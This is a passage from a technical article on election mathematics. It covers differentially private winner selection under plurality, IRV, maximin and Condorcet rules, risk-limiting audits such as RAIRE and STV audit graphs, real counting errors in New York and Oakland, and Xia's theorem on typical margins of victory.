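| 3 | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| 5 | 120 | 240 | 294 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 10,080 | 10,413 |

The average error is within the L1 radius, 2F, only if the fractional margin F is above 6, 120 or 5,040 ballots. Before the L1 result applies, any negative noisy counts must also be raised to zero and the counts rescaled to total n. Raising negative counts to zero never increases the error, because the true counts can't be negative, but rescaling can double it. To guarantee the right winner with 99% probability, F must therefore be about as large as the value in the last column.

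In the 100-ballot election, the radius is 9 under plurality and 2 under IRV, so the average error of 12 exceeds both. In the million-ballot version, the IRV radius is 20,000, so the noise hardly matters. But with ten candidates, the average error is about 7.3 million, more than the largest possible distance between two histograms of a million ballots.

For some rules, this comparison is too pessimistic. With seven candidates, each first-place total is the sum of 720 noisy counts, whose errors partly cancel. By the normal approximation, a plurality margin of about 160 ballots is enough if the counter adds up the noisy counts without repairing them.

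Adding noise directly to the scores is better still, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a straightforward way to make many voting rules private. Changing one ballot changes at most two first-place totals, each by one, so the noise scale is again 2/ε, but plurality needs only m noisy numbers. With probability at least 1 − γ, every error is at most 2 ln(m/γ)/ε. The winner is then right, by the plurality certificate, if the margin exceeds 2 ln(m/γ)/ε + 1, or about 14 ballots with seven candidates.

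This works less well for rules that use pairwise margins. Reversing one ballot changes each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairwise margins by two, so the noise on each must have a scale of m(m − 1)/ε. For maximin with seven candidates, the corresponding calculation gives a required margin of about 320 ballots.

### Weights based on the margin

Hillebrand and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing only a randomly chosen winner. Their method computes the true winner and the whole-ballot margin M, then gives each possible outcome a weight:

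- the true winner has weight 1;
- every other outcome has weight e^(−εM/2).

The method draws one outcome with probability proportional to its weight. This is a case of the exponential mechanism, a standard tool in differential privacy that gives each outcome a score and makes higher-scoring outcomes more likely to be drawn. Here the true winner scores 0 and every other outcome scores −M.

In the 100-ballot election, the plurality margin is 5, so b and c each have weight e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, and the method selects a with probability 86%. Under IRV, where the margin is 2, it selects the true winner, b, with probability 58%.

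The method is private because one changed ballot changes every outcome's score by at most one:

- If the true winner stays the same, that candidate still scores 0. All other scores change by the same amount as the margin, which is at most one.
- If the true winner changes, both margins are 1. The old winner's score falls from 0 to −1, the new winner's rises from −1 to 0, and all others stay at −1.

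Each weight therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the total weight. An outcome's probability is its weight divided by the total, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

For the accuracy guarantee, suppose there are m + 1 outcomes, because some rules can also return "no winner". The total weight is at least 1, so the probability of a wrong outcome is at most m × e^(−εM/2). This is below γ if M ≥ 2 ln((m + 1)/γ)/ε. Hillebrand and colleagues use a general theorem about the exponential mechanism and add one ballot, which gives a sufficient margin of

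2 ln((m + 1)/γ)/ε + 1.

For m = 3, γ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is 2 ln 400 + 1 = 12.98, or 13 ballots. It rises to 14 ballots for five candidates and 15 for seven, and doesn't depend on the number of voters.

The general privacy proof gives a bound on ε that is twice as large as necessary here. When the winner stays the same, all the losing weights rise or fall together, so the change in the total weight partly offsets the change in each one. When the winner changes, the total weight stays the same. In both cases, probabilities change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The method could therefore use weights of e^(−εM) and still be ε-private, which would reduce the sufficient margin in the example from 13 ballots to 6.

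The winner's name alone doesn't tell readers how reliable the result is. Officials could also publish the margin with Laplace noise added. The noise would have scale 1/ε because one ballot changes the margin by at most one. With ε = 1, the published figure would overstate the true margin by more than 3.9 ballots only 1% of the time. Publishing both the winner and the noisy margin would use a total privacy allowance of 2ε.

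The method needs the exact margin, which is NP-hard to compute for maximin, so for that rule Hillebrand and colleagues use a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores. This value also changes by at most one per ballot and is at least (M − 1)/2. The sufficient margin rises to 4 ln(m/γ)/ε + 2, or 25 ballots in the three-candidate example.

### The smallest possible margin

Hillebrand and colleagues also prove that no central method can do much better. Their proof uses m elections with 2t voters each, where everyone in the i-th election ranks candidate cᵢ first. Each election has a margin of at least t under any rule that elects a candidate with a majority of first places.

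Suppose a private method is accurate at margin t. In the first election, it names c₁ with probability at least 1 − γ, so the other m − 1 candidates share a probability of at most γ. One of them, cᵢ, has a probability of at most γ/(m − 1). Changing all 2t ballots gives the i-th election, where cᵢ must have a probability of at least 1 − γ. Privacy allows the probability to grow by a factor of at most e^(2tε), so

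t ≥ ln((m − 1)(1 − γ)/γ)/(2ε).

In the three-candidate example, this means at least 3 ballots. The lower and upper bounds both grow in proportion to log(m/γ)/ε, so only the constant factor remains open. A similar proof covers scoring rules such as veto, which do not always elect a candidate whom a majority of voters rank first.

Not every voting rule has a sufficient margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Hillebrand and colleagues construct an artificial rule that declares a winner only if nearly all voters rank the same candidate first. With suitable settings, its sufficient margin doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

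### When each voter adds noise

Local privacy removes the need for a trusted counter but requires much larger margins. With two candidates and ε = 1, voters can report their true favourite about 73% of the time and the other candidate otherwise. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so each report is private. On average, the reported lead is 46% of the true lead, so the counter divides the reported lead by 0.46 to estimate the true lead.

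The random errors from n separate choices remain, but they partly cancel, so their sum grows with √n instead of n. The corrected lead has a standard deviation of about 1.9√n, or 1,900 votes in an electorate of a million. At that size, the local method requires a margin of about 2,230 ballots to name the right winner with 99% probability, compared with 13 for the central method. With four million voters, the margin required by the local method doubles, while the central method still requires 13.

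No local method can avoid the √n. Suppose voters favour a independently, either all with probability ½ + θ/2 or all with probability ½ − θ/2, and the counter has to find out which. Each private report carries information of order ε²θ², so n reports carry information of order nε²θ². The counter can tell the two cases apart only if θ is at least of order 1/(ε√n), which means a margin of at least order √n/ε.

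Rules that use more information need larger margins. For maximin, each voter reports on m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates. The noise needed to hide these reports grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so the sufficient margin is of order m√n.

Plurality with runoff also needs a comparison of every pair of candidates if voters report only once, because the finalists aren't known in advance. If voters can answer in two rounds, the counter first estimates the first-place totals and then asks only about the two finalists. A margin of order √n is then sufficient. For Condorcet, Hillebrand and colleagues use a knockout tournament with about log₂ m rounds, then check that its winner beats every other candidate. This requires a margin of order √(mn).

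The difference is greatest for IRV. Voters who report only once must state their favourite within every set of two or more candidates who might remain. With m candidates there are 2^m − m − 1 such sets, or 1,013 for ten candidates, so the noise on each score grows roughly with 2^(m/2). Voters who answer round by round report only their favourite among the candidates still in the race. Each of the m − 1 rounds can use only ε/(m − 1) of the privacy allowance ε, which multiplies the noise by about m. Errors can add up over the rounds, as in the IRV certificate, which brings the sufficient margin to order m²√n. With ε = 1 and ten candidates, the noise in each score is about 4 times as large for single reports as for round-by-round answers. With twenty candidates, it is about 58 times as large.

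The table gives the order of the sufficient and necessary margins. It leaves out ε, γ and, for local privacy, logarithmic factors. Here c is a positive constant.

| Rule | Central: sufficient and necessary | One report: sufficient | One report: necessary | Several rounds: sufficient | Several rounds: necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log m | √n | √n | √n | √n |
| Maximin | log m | m√n | m√n | m√n | √n |
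| Plurality with runoff | log m | m√n | m√n | √n | √n |
| Condorcet | log m | m√n | m√n | √(mn) | √n |
| IRV | log m | 2^(m/2) × √n | Smaller of n/m and 2^(c√m) × √n | m²√n | √n |

The lower bounds for single reports, except the one for plurality, come from the problem of estimating how many people have each combination of yes-or-no attributes. The proof encodes each person's attributes as ballots and adds public ballots, so that the winner shows whether at least a chosen number of people share a given combination. The private reports don't depend on the question, so the counter can reuse them with different public ballots. A voting method that worked at much smaller margins would therefore estimate these counts more accurately than known limits allow. The bounds apply only to methods with a very small error probability.

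For IRV with single reports, a wide gap remains between 2^(m/2) and 2^(c√m). With several rounds, the sufficient margins for IRV, Condorcet and maximin grow with the number of candidates, but the lower bounds don't. Hillebrand and colleagues think that closing this gap for IRV and Condorcet is beyond current techniques, because existing proofs of such bounds need an exponential number of possible outputs and an election with m candidates has only m.

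### Why IRV is hard for fast private methods

The central bound of order log m for IRV assumes unlimited computing time, because the method needs the exact margin. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time private method can match its accuracy unless NP is contained in BPP, which few researchers expect. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third.

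The theorem rules out methods that meet two accuracy requirements at once, for positive constants C, D and K with D > 4C:

- at margins of at least C ln(m)/ε, the method is right with some fixed positive probability;
- at margins of at least m^K, it is wrong with probability at most 1/m^D.

The margin-weighted method meets both for suitable constants. The proof that no fast method can do so uses the elections that encode logic puzzles. Candidate w wins each of these elections, by a margin of 1 if the puzzle has a solution and by a very large margin if it doesn't. If the puzzle has a solution, then for any k up to a large limit, changing k ballots can make the rival a win by a margin of at least k/2.

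Suppose a fast private method met both requirements. We could run it about m^D/3 times on the original election and see whether it always names w:

- If the puzzle has no solution, the margin is enormous. The probability of even one error in all these runs is at most one third.
- If the puzzle has a solution, changing k = 4C ln(m)/ε ballots gives an election in which a wins by enough for the method to name a with a fixed positive probability. Privacy means that it must also name a in the original election, with a probability of at least about e^(−εk) = m^(−4C). Since D is greater than 4C, a will probably appear at least once in m^D/3 runs when m is large.

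The runs would therefore solve the puzzle with an error probability of at most one third. Privacy and accuracy are each easy to achieve alone. Counting an IRV election is easy, and a method that ignores the ballots and picks a candidate at random is perfectly private.

Fast methods can still work when the margin is larger. In one, a trusted counter adds Laplace noise to the scores in each round, dividing the privacy allowance equally among the rounds. For ten candidates, the IRV certificate then needs a margin of about 2,900 ballots to guarantee the right winner, while the margin-weighted method needs about 15. With only a few candidates, the exact margin is quick to compute, so the margin-weighted method is also fast and the larger margin is unnecessary.

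### Other approaches to private elections

Li and colleagues add noise to the head-to-head comparisons and repeat the process until some candidate beats every other. In one of their examples, with five candidates and 101 voters, 51 voters rank a₁ first, followed by a₂, a₃, a₄ and a₅, while the other 50 have the same order but put a₁ last. Candidate a₁ therefore beats every rival by one vote. With Laplace noise of scale 2 on each pairwise margin, a₁ wins only 44% of the time and a₂ wins 56%, because all four of a₁'s comparisons are close but only one of a₂'s is.

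The margin of victory here is 1, so no private method can be very reliable. The margin-weighted method would still make a₁ the most likely winner, since the true winner always has the largest weight. So would Li and colleagues' version with randomised response, which reverses each head-to-head result with a fixed probability, however close the result was.

A private method can guarantee the Condorcet winner at most e^ε times the chance of any rival. Suppose a method always makes the Condorcet winner at least α times as likely to win as any rival, and changing one ballot changes the Condorcet winner from w to x. The ratio of w's probability to x's must then fall from at least α to at most 1/α, a factor of at least α². Privacy allows each probability to change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the ratio can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε), and α can't exceed e^ε. A method in Li, Liu and colleagues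 (2025), *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy*, reaches this limit by applying randomised response to the Condorcet winner. With three candidates and ε = 1, this method gives the Condorcet winner a 58% chance of winning. The margin-weighted method has no better ratio in the closest elections, but the true winner's chance rises towards 100% as the margin grows.

Liu and colleagues avoid adding noise by assuming that observers are uncertain about the votes. They model each vote as an independent draw from a distribution in which every ranking has positive probability. They prove that in a large electorate, even the exact histogram then reveals very little about any one voter. The guarantee depends on the expected number of ballots with the rarest ranking. With ten candidates and a million voters, this number is below one, so the theorem gives no useful protection.

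They also measure how much the winner alone reveals, as the largest effect one vote can have on the probability of any result. This effect falls exponentially with the number of voters, n, if the observer expects a clear winner, but only in proportion to 1/√n if the observer expects a close race. For 50 voters, three candidates and uniformly random rankings, it is about 0.12 under Borda and 0.11 under plurality. An exact result therefore reveals more about individual votes in a close election, where added noise is also more likely to change the winner.

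Evidence from ordinary elections suggests that exact counts seldom reveal anyone's vote with certainty. Kuriwaki and colleagues studied more than two million ballots from Maricopa County, Arizona, in the 2020 general election, and found that publishing every anonymous ballot record could reveal about 0.0003% of the votes for president, and at least one choice for about 0.17% of voters. An outsider can be certain of a vote only when everyone in a reporting unit votes the same way. These figures exclude cases where the records only rule out a choice, or where a vote buyer checks for a combination of choices agreed in advance. Complete rankings make such checks much easier.

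## Checking official counts

Cast vote records show how the voting system read each ballot. They can reveal how a person voted, but they also let officials check a count with little work. If officials can match every record to its paper ballot, they can draw some ballots at random and see whether each one matches its record.

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballot records that would have to be wrong for the count to have named the wrong winner. For IRV in the million-ballot version of the example election, that number is 10,000. The margin is calculated from the same records, so it can't show whether that many are wrong. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that tests whether they are.

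The paper ballots must also be trustworthy. If someone altered or removed ballots before the audit, comparing the rest with their records may not reveal it. *More style, less work* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2020) therefore starts from paper ballots, generally marked by hand, that officials can show were kept secure throughout.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand, and it is chosen in advance. With a limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. A winner confirmed by the audit isn't necessarily 95% certain to be right, because that probability also depends on how often counts go wrong. According to Ek and colleagues, about fifteen American states require or authorise such audits.

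An audit that compares ballots with their records goes roughly as follows.

1. Officials find an upper limit on the number of ballots from something other than the voting system, such as signatures in the pollbooks. If there are more records than ballots, they can't confirm the outcome.
2. They fix the electronic records before drawing any ballots, so that nobody can adjust a record afterwards.
3. They draw ballots using a random seed. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) lists three conditions: officials must publish the seed and the algorithms, and observers must be able to see every audited ballot.
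4. People read each drawn ballot and compare it with its record. If they can't find a ballot, they assume whatever casts the most doubt on the result.
5. They calculate the risk from the comparisons so far. If it is at or below the limit, they stop and the result stands. Otherwise, they draw more ballots or count everything by hand.

*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that auditors may switch to a full count at any time, since this can't increase the risk of approving a wrong result. If the full count finds a different winner, its result replaces the reported one. An unlucky sample of ballots can also force a full count when the reported winner was right, which takes extra work but does no other harm.

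The risk calculation depends on how each discrepancy affects the winner's lead. If a record shows a vote for the winner but the paper shows one for the rival, the count overstated the lead by two votes. If the paper is blank, the overstatement is one vote. Errors in the other direction understate the lead, and finding them makes the result more secure.

The Berkeley course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derive a widely used formula. Let μ be the lead in votes divided by the number of ballots, and let γ be a number slightly above 1. The measured risk starts at 1, and every ballot drawn multiplies it by 1 − μ/(2γ). A discrepancy multiplies it again. With γ = 1.1 and a single rival, the extra factors are:

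| Discrepancy | Extra factor |
|---|---|
| Lead overstated by two votes | 11 |
| Lead overstated by one vote | 1.83 |
| Lead understated by one vote | 0.69 |
| Lead understated by two votes | 0.52 |

If γ were exactly 1, a single two-vote overstatement would make the measured risk infinite and force a full count.

When every record matches, the risk falls to the limit α after about

n = 2γ × ln(1/α)/μ

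ballots. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, use this formula, which they take from the statistician Philip Stark. For a risk limit of 5% and γ = 1.1, it comes to 6.6/μ. In the million-ballot election, a leads b by 9% of the ballots under plurality, so about 73 ballots are enough. If the lead were only 0.2%, the audit would need about 3,300. One two-vote overstatement would add roughly 60 ballots to the first audit and 2,600 to the second.

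The number of ballots an audit needs depends on which ballots officials draw from, even though the formula doesn't include the number of voters. Glazer and colleagues give the example of a contest that has a 10% lead and appears on only a tenth of a county's ballots. If officials draw from the whole county, the audit needs 721 ballots, because most of them don't include the contest. If officials know which ballots contain the contest and draw only from those, about 64 are enough.

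### Why polling takes more ballots

Some voting systems can't match a record to its paper ballot. Auditors can still sample ballots, much as a pollster samples voters, and count the votes on them. This is called a ballot-polling audit, and it needs far larger samples in close races.

In a comparison audit, the reported winner can be wrong only if at least a share v of the records are wrong, where v is the margin of victory divided by the number of ballots. The chance that n random draws miss all the wrong records is then at most (1 − v)ⁿ. This limit falls to 5% after about 3/v draws, so halving the margin roughly doubles the sample needed. Ek and colleagues simulated such audits for an election with 100,000 ballots and no errors. The average sample was 30 ballots for a margin of 10%, 312 for 1% and 3,292 for 0.1%.

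In a polling audit, even a perfectly counted election produces plenty of ballots for the loser. The winner's expected lead in the sample grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows with √n. For the lead to stand out, n must be proportional to 1/m², where m is the winner's lead as a share of the votes for the two candidates. Glazer and colleagues give the expected sample for a common polling method, BRAVO, as about

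2 ln(1/α)/m².

For a 10% lead and a 5% risk limit, a polling audit is expected to check 608 ballots, compared with 64 for a comparison audit. For a 1% lead, the polling formula gives about 60,000 ballots, compared with about 660 for a comparison audit.

### Auditing a ranked election

An audit designed for plurality doesn't automatically work for IRV. Sarwate and colleagues describe the hand tally that San Francisco used for its ranked elections. In randomly chosen precincts, officials checked how many first, second and third choices each candidate received, and ran a small IRV count. But those totals don't show which choices appeared together on a ballot. A city task force constructed two sets of ballots that look identical in this tally but elect different winners.

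One remedy is to audit every elimination as a separate plurality contest. Unfortunately, this can make an easy election look impossible to audit. Blom and colleagues give an example with 21,999 ballots, with the candidates here called A to E:

| Ballot | A | B | CB | CA | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 499 |

E is eliminated first, one vote behind D. Confirming this by polling would take an expected 13 million draws, although the order in which D and E are eliminated doesn't affect who wins.

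It helps to treat weak candidates as a group. D and E together have 999 votes, fewer than any other candidate, so both must be eliminated before the others, whichever of them goes first. The closest remaining elimination is C's, with a margin of 1,000 votes, and a comparison audit of it needs about 145 ballots. In Oakland's 2010 mayoral election, which had 122,264 ballots, Sarwate and colleagues found that one elimination had a margin of only 83 votes, but eliminating eight of the eleven candidates together raised the smallest margin to 1,627.

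But an auditor needs to confirm only the winner. A starts with 10,000 votes and keeps them throughout. While A is still in the race, C can hold at most 5,000 ballots, D at most 500 and E at most 499, so A can't be eliminated before any of them. If B is the last rival, A wins 12,000 to 9,000. The smallest lead in this argument is 3,000 votes, which an auditor can confirm by checking only about 48 ballots.

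RAIRE is an algorithm that searches for the set of such statements expected to require the least auditing work. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) presents SHANGRLA, a single method for testing all of them. Each ballot scores 1 if it supports the statement, 0 if it counts against it and ½ if it does neither. The statement is true exactly when the average score over all ballots is above ½.

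For the 100-ballot election under IRV, three statements are enough to prove that b won:

| Statement | Votes | Average score | Comparison sample | Polling sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b has more first places than c | 31 to 29 | 0.51 | 330 | 9,030 |
| b beats a head to head | 54 to 46 | 0.54 | 82 | 950 |
| b beats c head to head | 65 to 35 | 0.65 | 22 | 68 |

The sample sizes are calculated for the million-ballot version with the formulas in *RAIRE*, assuming a 5% risk limit and no errors. If b has more first places than c, b can't be last in the first round, however many first places a has. One of the others is eliminated, and b then beats the one who remains.

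The same ballots can test all three statements, so a comparison audit needs about 330 ballots, the largest of the three sample sizes. Each test can use the full 5% risk limit because, if b did not really win, at least one statement is false, and that statement has at most a 5% chance of passing.

For rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, such as maximin, Copeland and ranked pairs, an audit needs to check only the two head-to-head statements, and the sample falls to about 82. Sarwate and colleagues recommend this approach whenever the count shows a Condorcet winner. If it doesn't, the audit depends on how the rule resolves the cycle. In 2013, they called a risk-limiting audit for the Schulze rule an open problem.

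RAIRE needs the electronic records to choose its statements, so it can't check an election that people counted by hand. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) introduces AWAIRE, a method that works without those records.

### Statements or the margin

Sarwate and colleagues also proposed an audit in which auditors compute the IRV margin, or a lower bound on it, and test whether the number of wrong records could be that large. Ek and colleagues developed this into what they call a mismatch-based audit, which classifies each record only as matching its ballot or not.

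The two approaches need similar samples when the records are accurate. Changing one ballot changes the lead in any of the statements above by at most two, so half the smallest lead is a lower bound on the margin of victory. In the 100-ballot election, this bound is 1, equal to the fractional IRV margin. In the million-ballot version, checking the statements requires about 330 ballots. A mismatch-based audit with the same 1% margin needed about 312 in simulations by Ek and colleagues, who used a different statistical test.

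The difference appears when some records are wrong, because a mismatch-based audit assumes that every error hurts the winner as much as possible. For a margin of 1% and 100,000 ballots, the average samples were:

| Share of records that are wrong | 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots examined | 312 | 483 | 1,143 | 95,137 |

Suppose a scanner in the million-ballot IRV election recorded 20,000 abc ballots as acb. Two per cent of the records would be wrong, which is twice the margin, so a mismatch-based audit would almost certainly end in a full count. Under the statements, these errors are harmless because they don't affect first places or the comparison of a and b, and correcting them increases b's lead over c.

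Ek and colleagues compared the two methods on 107 real IRV elections and found the same pattern. When the number of mismatches was far below the margin, the mismatch-based audit needed negligibly more ballots than RAIRE. When mismatches were common but couldn't change the winner, it could require a full hand count where RAIRE needed a fairly small sample.

Auditing against the margin works for any voting rule with a known lower bound on the margin, and it is easier to explain to the public. This matters most for elections that fill several seats. In Glasgow's four-seat East Centre ward in 2022, at least 182 of 6,957 ballots would have to be wrong to change who was elected. In simulations, confirming the outcome required checking an average of 115 ballots when the records were perfect and 191 when 0.3% were wrong.

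### Audit graphs for several seats

Auditing by statements is harder under STV, because a ballot's value depends on when earlier candidates won their seats. *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024) develops statements for two-seat elections. *STV Audit Graphs* (Heitzmann, September 2026) presents a method for any number of seats.

An audit graph maps the different ways a count could go. Each point records who is still in the race, who has won a seat and when they won it. Each line is a possible decision to elect or eliminate someone. Starting from the first round, the graph includes every decision that could follow if the candidates' tallies at that stage were wrong by a total of at most M votes. If every path through the graph elects the same people, errors of this size can't change the outcome.

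Heitzmann proves that more than M/2 ballots must then change to alter who is elected. The L1 guarantee has the same factor of two. The 100-ballot election under IRV is a simple case with one seat. With M = 2, errors in the first round can at most tie b and c at 30 votes each, and the tie-breaking order then eliminates c as before. No other decision can change, so the margin is greater than M/2 = 1. It must therefore be at least 2, which is its exact value.

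The bound is often lower than the true margin because the graph allows different errors in each round, so one path may rely on some wrong ballots in the first round and others in the second. The theorem also requires M to be no larger than the quota, and it requires a further allowance where at least two candidates on a path might have won seats despite falling short of the quota in the records. In Heitzmann's tests, this allowance mattered in only one election, where it reduced M from 75 to 73.

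The largest graphs are for Australian Senate elections. In Victoria in 2025, 65 candidates competed for six seats, and voters cast 4.1 million ballots. Heitzmann first shows that 42 weak candidates must be eliminated before the strongest ones, which makes the rest of the graph small enough to compute. Computing it proves that at least 11,500 ballots must change to alter the result. The best known upper bound on this minimum is 16,021.

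To audit the count with the graph, auditors test every decision that would lead out of it. Each test checks that one candidate is ahead of another, or that a candidate is above or below the quota. If every test succeeds, the true count stays inside the graph and the reported winners are correct. Auditors can ignore a mismatch that doesn't affect the lead they are testing.

Heitzmann simulated such audits with deliberately poor records, of which 2% were wrong. These are some of the results for the more successful of his two statistical tests:

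| Election | Seats | Ballots cast | M | Ballots to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis Board of Taxation, 2025 | 2 | 106,682 | 8,467 | 133 |
| Portland, Oregon, District 2, 2024 | 3 | 77,024 | 2,739 | 308 |
| Victoria Senate, 2025 | 6 | 4,101,762 | 20,000 | 20,508 |
| Western Australia Senate, 2025 | 6 | 1,622,016 | 2,850 | 108,134 |

This test relies on a normal approximation and needs a sample size fixed in advance. The alternative test, which counts mismatches, lets auditors stop as soon as they have enough evidence, but it failed in most of the elections. Heitzmann notes that real error rates are typically below 0.2%, and that the alternative succeeds much more often at those rates.

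Neither test could confirm the result of a council election in New South Wales, where 21 votes out of nearly 20,000 decided the last round. The nine-seat elections in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have a similar problem, because the race for the last seat is nearly always extremely close. Heitzmann suggests auditing the first eight seats there.

### Two counts that went wrong

New York City used IRV in its June 2021 Democratic primary for mayor. On 29 June, the Board of Elections published a preliminary count in which Eric Adams led Kathryn Garcia by just under 16,000 votes in the final round. The Adams campaign pointed out that the total was more than 100,000 votes higher than on election night. The Board withdrew the figures that evening because staff had failed to remove about 135,000 test ballots from the system.

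Removing about 16,000 of Adams's ballots would have reversed that final round. The count contained more than eight times that many false ballots, so no one could tell from its margin whether Adams was ahead. He still led the corrected count by 14,755 votes. The first step of a comparison audit, checking the number of records against an independent limit on the number of ballots, would have caught the error without anyone examining a ballot.

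The 2022 Oakland school board election was much closer, and the error gave Nick Resnick the seat that Mike Hutchinson had won. In the faulty count, Hutchinson was eliminated with 41 fewer first-place votes than Pecolia Manigo. Changing 21 ballots would have given him the seat, so the margin was at most 21 ballots, or about 0.08% of the total. The error affected 235 ballots, more than eleven times as many.

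Alameda County had already certified Resnick as the winner when the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition, an advocacy group, checked the data and alerted the registrar. Comparing paper ballots with their records might never have revealed the mistake, because the fault was in the counting software, and a record could match its ballot and still not be counted.

Ek and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the reported outcome as the result of applying the voting rule to the records. In practice, someone has to recount the records with independent software before the audit begins. RAIRE would also have exposed the error, because if the records elect Hutchinson, no set of true statements about them can imply that Resnick won.

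### Uncounted and incomplete ballots

On election night, some ballots are missing from the histogram. Officials can temporarily enter each one as a blank record, which keeps the total fixed. Auditors do the same for ballots that have no electronic record.

As with lost ballots, comparing scores works better here than the L1 test. Suppose the million ballots in the example are only those counted so far. Under plurality, a leads by 90,000 votes, so a is sure to win if fewer than 90,000 ballots are outstanding, twice as many as the L1 test allows. Under IRV, b leads c by 20,000 first places, so b is safe if fewer than 20,000 ballots are outstanding.

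New York's corrected preliminary count did not include roughly 125,000 absentee ballots, so a lead of 14,755 votes could not settle the race. Adams eventually won by 7,197 votes. A news organisation may reasonably call such a race earlier by estimating how the remaining ballots will split, but that is a forecast that depends on the estimate being right.

The proof of the L1 guarantee still works when the histogram has extra rows for truncated rankings and blank ballots. However, the margin must then also allow changes to truncated rankings, and this can lower the margin but never raise it.

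Losing only the later choices on some ballots can change an IRV winner. Suppose a scanner reads nine of the 23 cba ballots in the 100-ballot election as ranking only c. The first choices stay the same, so an audit that checked only those would find nothing wrong. Candidate c still goes out first, but the nine ballots no longer pass to b, so a wins the final round by 46 to 45.

Even when the paper and the record agree, the law determines how to count a ballot with a skipped ranking. If a voter leaves first place blank and ranks c second, the ballot may be a valid vote for c or no vote at all, depending on the local rule. Officials can count the ballots with such gaps. If that number is smaller than the margin, applying the wrong rule to them can't change the winner. Otherwise, the safest check is to run the count under each possible rule and see whether the winner changes.

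## Typical margins and random errors

In the million-ballot election, 10,000 well-chosen changes are enough to unseat b under IRV, but random errors do far less damage. Replacing half a million randomly chosen ballots with uniformly random rankings only reduces b's expected first-round lead over c from 20,000 to 10,000, because the new rankings favor no candidate on average. The actual lead typically differs from 10,000 by about 700 votes, so b still wins almost every time.

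The margin of victory is based on the worst possible placement of errors, so a result can be much safer than its margin suggests. How much safer depends on the usual size of margins and on how often small random errors change the winner.

### Voters who decide independently

Xia asks how large the margin is when each of n voters independently draws a ballot from the same fixed probabilities. With two candidates, each ballot raises or lowers candidate a's lead by one, and the margin is about half the absolute value of that lead.

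If each of n voters is equally likely to choose either candidate, the lead averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n. With a million voters, the margin is below 340 ballots about half the time and above 1,290 only 1% of the time. If each voter instead chooses a with probability 51%, a's expected lead is 20,000, and the margin is 10,000, give or take 500. Quadrupling the number of voters doubles the typical margin in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

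To extend this to ranked elections, Xia uses generalized scoring rules, a broad class that he and Conitzer had defined earlier. Each such rule assigns a list of numbers to every ranking and adds up these lists over all the ballots. The winner depends only on which totals are larger than others and which are equal.

For plurality, the totals can be each candidate's first-place votes, and for maximin and ranked pairs, they can be the pairwise margins. For IRV, they can be each candidate's votes within every possible set of remaining candidates, which makes 12 totals when there are three candidates. Bucklin can also be described with totals, because one that grows by half a point per ballot can serve as the majority threshold.

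In his paper on vote operations, Xia notes that anonymity, homogeneity and a weak form of consistency characterise these rules. Consistency means that if two groups of voters elect the same candidate separately, they should also do so together. Dodgson's rule is outside the class because it isn't homogeneous.

### The dichotomy theorem

Xia's theorem fixes the candidates, the rule and a positive probability for every ranking. The rule must also be continuous, a technical condition on ties that all the rules in his paper satisfy. As n grows, exactly one of the following is true:

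- The margin is of order √n. For any ε > 0, there is a constant β such that the margin lies between √n/β and β√n with a limiting probability of at least 1 − ε.
- The margin is of order n. For some constant β > 0, the probability that it is at least βn tends to 1.

The proof compares the totals. If two totals have different expected values, the difference between them grows in proportion to n, so changing a few ballots can't reverse their order. If their expected values are equal, they differ only by chance, by an amount of order √n, and changing ballots on that scale can reorder them. There are plenty of ballots of each kind to change, since every ranking has positive probability.

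The margin is of order √n if different orders of the tied totals elect different candidates. If every order elects the same candidate, changing the winner requires reversing a difference of order n. By continuity, leaving some of the ties unbroken doesn't elect anyone else.

A tie between two weak candidates does not by itself make the margin small. For example, if a has 60% of the first places and b and c have 20% each, IRV may eliminate either b or c first, but a wins regardless and the margin is of order n.

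The same voters can also fall into different cases under different rules. If the percentages from the 100-ballot election are used as probabilities, with one percentage point moved from bca to cba, then b and c are each expected to get 30% of the first places. Under IRV, b wins if c is eliminated first, and a wins if b is eliminated first, so with a million voters the margin is typically a few hundred ballots. Under maximin, b is expected to beat a by 54% to 46% and c by 64% to 36%, so the margin is about 40,000 ballots.

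Homogeneity matters here because the artificial rule described earlier lacks it and fits neither of the two cases. Under that rule, b wins only with a lead of at least n^γ. If γ = ¾ and a million voters choose by coin toss, a almost always wins, and electing b takes about 15,800 changed ballots. That number grows in proportion to n^¾.

The vote operations paper extends the result to other ways of changing an election, such as adding or deleting ballots, and drops the requirement that every ranking have positive probability. The number of operations needed is then zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite. It is zero if the aim is to elect someone who is already winning, and infinite if the allowed operations can't achieve the aim, as when someone who wants c to win can add only abc ballots.

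Xia points out that the theorem doesn't give the number of voters at which it starts to apply. Suppose each voter chooses a with probability 50.1%. With 10,000 voters, the expected lead corresponds to a margin of only 10 ballots, while chance moves it by about 50, so the election looks tied. With 100 million voters, the margin is about 100,000, give or take 5,000. He also leaves open which case is more common in practice.

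### What independence leaves out

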